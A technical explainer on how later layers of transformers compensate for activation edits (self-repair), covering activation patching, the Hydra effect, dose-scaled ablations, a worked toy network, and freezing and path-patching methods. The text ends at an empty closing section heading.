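# Making edits to a neural network's internal representations hold when later layers undo them

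## Activation edits and how later layers undo them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the numbers it receives, and one complete run through the layers is a forward pass. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what activations represent and how a trained network uses them. For example, a researcher might suspect that some of a language model's activations represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The most direct test is to change those activations in the middle of a forward pass, which is called an activation edit, and look at the output. The edit leaves the network's weights, the parameters it learned in training, unchanged.

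Later layers keep computing after an edit, which makes the result hard to interpret. They may restore the old value, as happened with an edited disc in a network that had learned the board game Othello, or they may add something that offsets the new value. The output then changes little or not at all, even though the network depends on the variable. Compensation, which many papers call self-repair, is any downstream change after an edit that moves the output back towards its unedited value.

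### How information moves through a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it. Writing r for the residual stream after a given layer and r_prev for its value one layer earlier, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

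r′ = r_prev + Attn(r_prev)

r = r′ + MLP(r′)

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token position separately. Attn is the attention module, a set of heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their content to the current position's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

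Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the initial embedding and all the updates so far. A later layer can cancel a value by adding its opposite, and it has the information to do so because its input is the whole sum.

Attention can also undo an edit, because an edit at one position leaves the earlier positions unchanged. If one of them holds a second copy of the variable, a later attention head can fetch it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that heads read the current position and all preceding ones, while the feed-forward part reads only its own position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that heads can recover information many layers after an earlier layer wrote it at another token.

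### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers usually find a variable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one site. A site is any single place where an edit is possible, such as a layer, a token position, an attention head, a neuron or a subspace (a set of directions in activation space). A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, which is necessary but not sufficient for the network to use it, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes synthetic tasks on which networks encoded properties they did not need.

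Hence the edits. One kind deletes the variable. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how the main task suffers. For a property with two values and a probe that points along a direction w, the edit replaces an activation r with

r − (r·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is r without its component along w. Setting an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, is a cruder deletion, and both go by the name of ablation.

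Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter first runs the model on the Colosseum prompt without changes (the clean run), then runs it on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations (the source run). Finally, the experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" compared with the clean run. Because the prompts share their grammar and topic, the swap changes the landmark and little else, whereas deleting the activation could change more.

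Researchers who have a definite algorithm in mind prefer to call this operation an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the result as the model's output for a base input when chosen variables are set to the values they would have had on a source input. The experimenter makes the swap in both the network and the hypothesised algorithm, then compares the two outputs. *PLOT* (2026) states that the algorithm recomputes everything downstream of the swapped variable. The network does too, but it may have downstream parts with no counterpart in the algorithm.

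What all these experiments report is a difference between two runs. If M is a score computed from the output, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, the effect of an edit is

M(clean run) − M(edited run)

where the edited run has new values at the chosen sites and otherwise proceeds normally. That last condition is part of the definition of an intervention. In the formal theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a hard intervention replaces the mechanism of the chosen variable with a constant and leaves every other mechanism as it was. A mechanism that counteracts the edit is one of those others. So compensation does not mean that anybody made the edit badly.

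The resulting number is a total effect, the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain this with a three-node diagram in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. A acts on B both directly and through C. Forcing A to a new value and measuring the change in B gives the total effect, which includes both routes. Changing only the value that passes directly from A to B gives the direct effect. The effect through C can offset a large direct effect, so that the total effect is zero or even has the opposite sign.

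### From a null result to a false conclusion

If editing a variable in a transformer doesn't change its behaviour, this shows only that one edit at one site had no total effect on the chosen score for the inputs tested. The network may still use the variable. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about amnesic probing, where redundant representations or alternative pathways can preserve the behaviour after the deletion.

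Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation on which these methods rest, using two examples from philosophy. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would break the bottle without the other, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause. The same problem arises when a network has a spare copy of what an edit removes. In the second example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived had it never moved. Mueller uses this example to show that causal dependence can hold at each step of a chain without holding from start to end. The example also illustrates compensation fairly well.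 If the edit is the boulder and the later layers' response is the ducking, anyone who compares only the final outputs will conclude that the edit had no effect.

Some null results deserve less suspicion than this. Mueller acknowledges that simultaneous redundancy, as in the two-rocks example, had not been found in large language models when he wrote. He also notes that parallel contributions in a network mostly add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly report that when attention heads take over for a failed head, they usually replace only part of what was lost, and the original head's effect can still be detected. Finding no effect on a sensitive score is therefore some evidence that the model doesn't use the edited representation. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly later layers could have undone the edit, which the null result doesn't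 show.

Partial compensation also distorts ablation results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) lists several ways language models compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that an ablation can then both understate a component's importance and misattribute what it did. The choice of score can make an understated effect look like no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy in exploratory work, because these scores miss any contribution that doesn't push the answer over the threshold.

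### A toy network with a corrector

A network small enough to work out by hand shows where the effect of an edit goes. It has one variable, s, which is +1 or −1, and its correct output is y = s. An earlier token holds a copy, u = s. At the current token, layer 1 writes h = s, and the experimenter will edit h.

Layer 2 has two components. The corrector fetches u from the earlier token, compares it with h, and writes most of the difference:

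c = 0.8(u − h)

The user component passes on the value it finds:

g = h

Both read h at the same time, so g does not benefit from anything the corrector writes. The output combines the corrected value with the user component's contribution:

y = 0.3(h + c) + 0.7g

On a clean run, u and h agree and the corrector writes zero. With s = +1 the output is 0.3 + 0.7 = +1, and with s = −1 it is −1. Suppose the input is s = +1 and we overwrite h with −1, the value it has in a source run on s = −1. The copy u is still +1, so the corrector writes c = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The user component has read the edited value and gives g = −1. The output is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.52.

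| Run | u | h | c | g | h + c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, s = +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Clean, s = −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| s = +1, h edited to −1 | +1 | −1 | +1.6 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.52 |

An algorithm that simply outputs s predicts −1 for this swap, a change of 2 from the original +1. The edit produced a change of 1.52, and the corrector undid the other 0.48, about a quarter of the full change.

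After layer 2, a probe on h + c would read +0.6 and classify the variable as positive, as if the edit had failed, even though the output has changed sign. Testing whether an edited value survives in later layers therefore gives a different result here from testing whether the edit changed the behaviour. A survey of clean runs would not have revealed the corrector, because it writes zero on all of them. It becomes active only because the edit combines u = +1 with h = −1, which no input to this network produces. An off-distribution state is an internal state outside the range or the combinations of values that natural inputs produce.

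Running the experiment in the other direction does not help in the toy network. Editing h to +1 on the input s = −1 gives +0.52, with the same quarter of the effect missing. Reversing the direction does help with some kinds of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda show that when either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

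The loss in this example is mild because the user component carries most of the weight. Let the weight on the corrected value be a instead of 0.3, let the user component have the remaining 1 − a, and let the corrector write a fraction k of the difference instead of 0.8. The same edit on s = +1 then gives

y = −1 + 2ak

and the share of the effect that goes missing is the product ak, here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. With a = 0.9 and k = 0.8 the output is +0.44. More than a quarter of the full change still comes through, but an experimenter who scores only the sign of y will record a null.

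With a = 1 and k = 1, the edit does not change the output at all, because the formula reduces to y = h + u − h = u. It is fair to say that the network's output does not depend on h in this case, but it does depend on s, since y equals s on every input. The inference fails because it takes a null result about one site as a result about the variable.

### Three remedies

Researchers have three ways to make an edit hold, and each changes what the experiment measures. Freezing holds chosen later activations at fixed values, usually those from the clean run, so that they cannot respond to the edit. The experiment then measures the edit's direct effect instead of its total effect. A multi-site edit makes the same change to a variable at several sites in one forward pass, ideally at every site that holds a copy of it. This measures the sites' joint effect, but not each site's separate contribution.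 Distributed alignment search, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended to the language model Alpaca, trains a rotation of activation space so that swapping one subspace changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. It therefore measures how well the best subspace found in training produces the predicted changes.

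## What counts as compensation

The corrector in the toy network undid 0.48 of a change of 2. That figure comes from comparing two edited runs, one in which the corrector responds and one in which its output stays at its clean value of zero. The same comparison gives an exact definition. For an edit at one site and a set S of later components, the compensation by S is

C(S) = (effect with S held at its clean values) − (effect with S free)

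where an effect is the clean score minus the edited score, as before. If C(S) has the same sign as the effect with S held, S moved the output back towards its clean value. If it is also larger than that effect, S overcorrected. If it has the opposite sign, S passed the edit on or added to the damage.

The result depends on which components S includes. Holding only the corrector gives 2 − 1.52 = 0.48. Holding the user component as well gives 0.6 − 1.52 = −0.92, because the user component carries most of the edit's effect to the output, more than the corrector undoes. So a network can contain a strong corrector and still show no net compensation when S is everything downstream.

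*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this all-inclusive version. In its example, an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the compensation is 0.3. If removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct contribution, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

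### Five cases that look alike

Suppose a component P adds 1 to the logit of the correct answer and an edit removes that contribution. The table gives invented numbers for five ways the rest of the network might behave.

| Case | Rest of the network, clean | Rest of the network, edited | Logit, clean | Logit, edited | Drop | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
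| Backup | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Counterweight | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Normalisation | +14 | +14.7 | 15 | 14.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Redundancy | +0.7 | +0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

In **recomputation**, a later component rebuilds the variable from information the edit didn't change, such as a copy at an earlier token. The toy network's corrector does this. Freezing the component prevents this. Another fix is to edit the copy to match, so that the component rebuilds the new value.

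A **backup** is a component that stays inactive while P works normally and takes over when P's output is missing. The experimenter can freeze the backup or edit it together with P. Swapping in an output for P that is normal but wrong for the input may help distinguish a backup from recomputation. A backup that responds only to a missing signal should stay inactive, whereas a corrector that compares P's output with another copy should respond.

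A **counterweight** is a component that already pushes against P in the clean run and pushes less once P is removed. The network really does lose only 0.3, so the small drop accurately measures how much the output depends on P. Freezing the counterweight instead measures how much P contributes directly. Editing the counterweight along with P adds little, since it moves to its new value anyway.

Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component often shrinks that divisor, which enlarges each remaining contribution. In the table, they grow by 5%, although no component has computed anything new. Holding the divisor at its value from the unedited run removes the effect.

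**Redundancy.** A second copy was contributing all along and carries on as before. Nothing downstream changes, so this isn't compensation, even though part of the behaviour survives. Freezing can't help. A multi-site edit can reach both copies, and if the second copy lies in other directions at the same site, learning a better subspace may capture it too. (Where either copy alone suffices, as in an OR gate, removing one causes no drop at all.)

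The first four cases produce the same drop, so the output of a single ablation doesn't distinguish them. An experimenter also has to record what the later components were doing in the clean run.

### Early evidence from ablation

Wang and colleagues reported the first well-known case of compensation in 2022. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy this name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and two changes in other heads appeared to compensate. Some heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. Negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, had a weaker effect than before.

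Rushing and Nanda report that some backup heads move names in ordinary, unedited runs on more general text, so the word "backup" is misleading if it suggests a part that is otherwise idle. On the original task, the backup heads also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name needs moving, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually remove the signal when they act on it.

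McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They also ablated the layer, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how far that logit fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller.

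Later layers compensated for the ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit less after the ablation than in the clean run.

Two small functions illustrate the difference between a counterweight and a backup. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and let an edit set x to zero. If f = −x, f is an extreme counterweight: it always cancels x, so the output is zero before and after the edit. If f is zero when x = u and equals u otherwise, f is a backup with a switch, and the output stays at u because f replaces the missing x. The edit has no total effect in either case.

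At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct contribution to compensation explained 92% of the variance across all prompts. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the changes in attention and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early, while at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer. The most predictable compensation in the model therefore came mainly from MLPs suppressing the answer less, although the name "Hydra effect" suggests that other components replace the lost one.

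Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. The study also ruled out this explanation, because DeepMind had trained this model without dropout and it still compensated.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data and also tested other model families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for the change, but incompletely on average and very unevenly. For the same head, the repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another. They concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

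Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair too, with no attention or MLP layer after them to do the repairing. Only the final normalisation was left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the change in the correct token's logit in this case is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the lost contribution, which the smaller divisor also enlarges. Using the table's figures, the terms are 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 and 1.05 × (−1) = −1.05. Their sum is −0.3, whereas a fixed divisor would give −1, so the compensation is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The ratio exceeded one on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with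 its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in the same model, zeroing a helpful output sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

They estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but the figure is rough. They cap each token's value between 0 and 100%, call the result directional, and describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair.

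They traced part of the rest to single MLP neurons. For one head of Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most and picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons varied with the text, and none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of these tokens. Picking neurons by how much they changed after an ablation finds the ones that respond, but comparing only two points, before and after, can't show whether the response is gradual or switches on.

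### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues answer this in their preprint by varying the size of the edit. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They then measured the gap between the average logits of the correct and incorrect answer words.

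In each model they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried much of the judgement. Swapping the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the effect on the score. They then defined a dose, λ, for any value v that an experimenter might write into a core neuron:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement being tested. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the activation from the partner statement. Doses between +1 and −1 keep the activation between two values that the neuron takes on natural inputs.

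The scale shows how much ordinary ablations differ from one another. Suppose a core neuron has activation 3 on one true statement and 1 on its false partner. On a second pair, its activations are 2.2 and 1.8, and its average over the dataset is 2.2.

| Edit on the true statement | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Swap with the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Set to zero | −2 | −10 |
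| Set to the dataset average | +0.2 | +1 |

Zeroing the neuron pushes its signal past full reversal instead of neutralising it, and in the second pair pushes it ten times as far as a swap does. On the false statement of the first pair, however, zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. Setting the neuron to its average almost neutralises the signal in the first pair and changes nothing in the second, where the average equals the original value.

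Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt controls the dose no better. A donor statement of the same class gives a dose near +1, so little changes, and one of the opposite class gives a dose near −1. In the four models, the variance of these doses ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across core neurons, whereas a fair coin flip between +1 and −1 has a variance of 1. Average ablation reached doses as extreme as 5.1. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of these methods, and it differs from one prompt to the next. This might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but their experiments on ordinary text had no matched pairs from which to calculate a dose.

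### How later components respond

To measure a later component at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues made a second edit. They replaced that component's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the score fell. Call this fall E. A positive E means that the component was supporting the correct answer, and a negative E means that it was opposing it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

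E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ measures how the component responds to the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral fits the law well. Its intercept is −0.39 and its slope is −0.40, so the line predicts −0.79 in the clean run, −0.39 at the midpoint and about zero after a full swap. The measured values for true and false statements were −0.77 and −0.75 in the clean run, and +0.02 and +0.05 after the swap. A researcher who compared only the clean run and an ablation would see the neuron become more favourable to the answer and might call that repair. The whole line suggests instead that the neuron's opposition fades as the core's signal does.

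Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 downstream directions, two thirds of them single neurons. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a direction as following the law if its slope differed reliably from zero, without testing whether the response was straight. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of 52 to 16 is not an estimate for whole networks, because the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

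In a separate check of the response's shape, the researchers fitted lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend slightly. Beyond a full swap, the responses flatten, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

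Normalisation explained little of this. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons audited, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and for at most 0.6% at a full swap. Several neurons also switched from opposition to support, which a change of divisor can't cause because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because a swap replaces one normal value with another, while a deletion tends to shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues advise experimenters to keep freezing the divisor when they delete components.

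Three of the models had two core neurons, and editing both drew a stronger response than editing either one alone. In Gemma, the average change across 12 opposing directions after a full swap was 0.43 for the pair, against 0.34 and 0.13 for the separate neurons. According to the main text, the joint response at low doses exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The appendix reports this for Mistral, but Gemma's joint response of 0.43 is below the sum of its separate responses, 0.47. The safer conclusion is that editing only one of the two neurons leaves part of the signal in place, and later components respond to what remains.

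The preprint also covers the GPT-2 Small heads that Wang and colleagues had described. In this experiment, the researchers edited two name movers in layer 9 on 300 pairs of prompts and measured the ten known heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those were backup name movers. One negative name mover had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. The other negative name mover had a curved response. When the researchers also held the stronger one at its swapped value, the weaker one's response became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled, so the stronger head had been hiding most of the weaker one's response.

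### A standing coefficient or a reaction

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a coefficient, γ, that is a fixed property of the trained network and operates in every run. In their account, an ablation only releases opposition that was already there, whereas the earlier view was that components react to damage.

Their data are strong evidence against a switch in the directions they measured. The kind of component McGrath and colleagues described, inactive until something is wrong and then fully active, would jump as soon as the dose fell below +1. One with a higher threshold would stay flat and then rise. The measured response is instead nearly straight from the clean run to the full swap. The weights provide some support too, since how closely a component's input weights align with the core's output predicts the ranking of the slopes' sizes, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82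 across the four models. But this alignment predicts the size of a component's clean contribution about equally well, and it doesn't predict the slope's sign.

A straight line with a negative slope is weaker evidence that the component was already opposing something. The toy network's corrector shows why. Put its edited activation on the dose scale, so that h = λs, and the corrector writes 0.8(1 − λ)s. Measured with the two-part edit, its contribution is

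E = 0.48 − 0.48λ

This satisfies the law exactly and makes the corrector a counterweight by the preprint's definition, even though the corrector writes zero on every natural input. A reaction to damage can be proportional to the damage, in which case its slope is as fixed as a true counterweight's.

The clean contribution, own + γ, is zero for a corrector and negative for a component that opposes the answer in the clean run. Many of the strongest directions in the preprint have a negative clean contribution. One neuron in Qwen, for example, lowers the score by about 2.9 in the clean run and by only 0.5 after a full swap. Other directions do not oppose the answer in the clean run. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the clean run and +0.19 after the swap, which is the corrector's pattern. Another Mistral direction,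 with an intercept of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, supports the correct answer in the clean run and supports it more once the core changes. The relaxation of standing opposition therefore explains much of the compensation in this study, but the law does not show that it explains all of it.

The study is a preprint, and its scope is also narrow. The main experiments use one true-or-false task, read results only at the token after "Answer:", and include only prompts that the models had judged correctly. The GPT-2 test adds a second task, but the edit could reach only ten heads there. The authors leave open whether their account extends to text generation. They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that have almost no coupling to the core in the clean run and activate only after an ablation.

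## Freezing later activations

To freeze later activations, the experimenter records them in the clean run and writes them back during the edited run. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of each later component that will stay fixed.
2. Run it on the source prompt and save the value at the early site.
3. Rerun the clean prompt, overwriting the early site with the value from the source run.
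4. Whenever this run reaches one of the chosen later components, replace its new output with the saved one.
5. Let everything else compute normally, and read the score.

Step 1 saves the updates that attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream. Adding these frozen updates leaves the edited value in the stream. Fixing the residual stream itself at every token position would overwrite the edit, and the output would match the clean run however much the network depended on the variable. Running the procedure without the edit in step 3 should reproduce the clean output exactly, which is an easy way to check the code.

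### Total and direct effects as formulas

Let h be the early site's value in the clean run and h′ its value in the source run. S is the chosen set of later components. On the clean prompt, these components take the values S(h) when the site holds h and S(h′) when it holds h′. If Y is the score for a given combination of the two, then

total effect = Y(h, S(h)) − Y(h′, S(h′))

natural direct effect = Y(h, S(h)) − Y(h′, S(h))

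controlled direct effect at s = Y(h, s) − Y(h′, s)

The natural direct effect is the direct effect introduced earlier, which holds S at the values it would have had without the edit. The controlled direct effect holds S at a value s that the experimenter chooses and keeps the same in both runs. The two effects are equal for a given prompt when s is the clean value for that prompt, but they can differ when s is an average or comes from another prompt. The compensation C(S) defined earlier is the natural direct effect minus the total effect.

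An effect is direct only relative to S. If S contains every later attention head but no MLPs, an effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct.

### Leaving one route open

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used freezing to trace single connections in GPT-2 Small, a method they called path patching. They measured how one attention head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver) in four forward passes. In the first two, they recorded the model's activations on a sentence about Mary and John and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. In the third, they ran the original sentence with the sender's output replaced by its output from the altered sentence, froze every other head at its original output, and recorded the input that reached the receiver. In the fourth, they gave the receiver that input and let everything after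 it recompute.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Altering three of them, the name movers, lowered the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. Altering two others, the negative name movers, raised it. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, as the receiver. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These four affect the answer through other heads, so measuring only direct effects on the logits would have underestimated their influence.

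This form of path patching does not freeze the MLPs between sender and receiver, so they can still compensate for the edit. MLP compensation was the main kind that McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers of their Chinchilla model.

In the toy network, the edited activation h has three routes to the output. When h changes from +1 to −1, they contribute as follows:

| Route from h to y | Weight along the route | Share of the drop in y |
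|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Through the corrector | 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Through the user component | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.76 | 1.52 |

The shares add up because every step in the toy network is linear. Freezing both components of layer 2 leaves only the first route, and freezing the corrector alone leaves the first and third routes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy shared parts of the computation until each path has its own input. A network with two layer functions f₀ and f₁ and residual connections computes

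G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

in which x occurs four times, once per path. With a separate input for each occurrence, this becomes

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Giving only x₃ the source prompt changes what f₁ receives from f₀, while f₀'s direct contribution to the output stays clean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is a deterministic version of what the causal inference literature calls a path-specific effect. The drawback is that the number of paths doubles with each additional layer function of this kind.

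### Freezing a range of layers

Attribution graphs need a different version of freezing. Such a graph shows which features influence which others on one prompt, and how they affect the output. The features belong to a substitute network that researchers train to rebuild the model's MLP outputs from more interpretable parts. One feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several successive layers. To test a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

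Constrained patching starts from the clean run's MLP outputs and changes only the chosen feature's contribution to each output within a range of layers. It holds the outputs at these values, so the MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the change. The model computes normally from the end of the range, except that the attention patterns, which determine which positions each head reads from, stay at their clean values throughout. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so that each can respond to changes in earlier layers. This captures knock-on effects, but it repeatedly converts activations into features and back, and the errors from these conversions accumulate.

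Suppose feature A has the value 1, feature B copies A one layer later, and the output is A + 2B = 3. The experimenter sets A to 0. Constrained patching over a range that includes B holds B at 1, so the output falls to 2. Iterative patching lets B fall to 0, so the output also falls to 0. Constrained patching over a range that ends before B would give 0 as well. Extending the range covers more of the layers A writes to, but it also blocks more of the computation through which A affects the output.

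Constrained patching is also a weak test of a direct connection between two features, because with the attention patterns fixed, it largely repeats the linear calculation that produced the connection in the graph. Testing a chain of several features is more informative, because the model has to compute the steps in between.

### What the argument for freezing assumes

As a way of finding out whether a network uses a variable, freezing rests on this argument:

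1. If the network uses the variable at the edited site, changing it there changes the output unless something downstream undoes the change.
2. The frozen components include everything that would undo it.
3. A component held at its clean value cannot respond to the edit.
4. The frozen components carry none of the variable's legitimate effects.
5. The rest of the network treats the partly frozen state as it would a natural one.

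If all five premises hold and the output doesn't change, the network doesn't use the variable at that site. Premise 3 is true by construction. Freezing more components makes premise 2 more plausible but premise 4 less plausible, since any of those components may be part of how the network uses the variable.

The toy network shows how badly this can go. The input is s = +1 and the edit sets h to −1. With both components of layer 2 frozen, the corrector contributes 0 and the user component keeps its clean value of +1, so

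y = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = +0.4

The output keeps its sign and moves by only 0.6, compared with 1.52 when nothing was frozen. A variable the network depends on completely now looks almost unused, so this freezing has hidden more of the effect than the compensation did. Freezing only the corrector gives an output of −0.3 − 0.7 = −1, which is the full change.

Freezing the right component also works in the extreme version of the network, where a = 1 and k = 1 and the unfrozen edit had no effect. Holding the corrector at zero gives y = h = −1. In clean runs s does reach the output through h, but the unfrozen corrector masked this path when h was edited.

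In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) report a case in a real model where premise 4 fails. They asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct multiple-choice questions while a system prompt assigned it a persona such as "good student" or "Asian student". They selected questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. MLP layers 1 to 3 had a large total effect on the correct answer's logit relative to the other options, but only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect. Changing the first MLP's output at the persona word alone had nearly as much effect as changing it at every position.

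Freezing everything after the first MLP would have hidden this. The model computes the next token's logits at the last position, and only attention can carry a change there from an earlier token, such as the persona word. With every later attention head frozen, an edit confined to earlier tokens cannot affect those logits.

Lieberum and colleagues found a similar case in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect, because it moves information about the correct answer to the final token, where other heads convert it into a letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had total effects much smaller than their direct effects. Compensation would produce this. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't test the idea.

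Even a route that looks dispensable can carry legitimate information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a small two-layer transformer continues repeated text, for example by predicting "athan" after "N" when "Nathan" has appeared earlier. In the simplest account, second-layer heads copy the earlier continuation straight from its token embedding, and first-layer heads add nothing to what is copied. When they gave the routes through the first-layer heads unrelated input, 64.1% of the second-layer heads' effect on the model's loss was still explained. The figure rose to 86.2% when they restored the routes by which first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position.

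Freezing only the components that push the output back, such as the toy network's corrector, inflates the edit's measured effect. If many components shift slightly for unrelated reasons, freezing just the ones that happened to oppose the edit will make almost any site look important. Choosing the components on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another reduces this bias, but it doesn't show whether their opposition was part of the network's normal computation, as it is for a counterweight.

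### Which values to freeze

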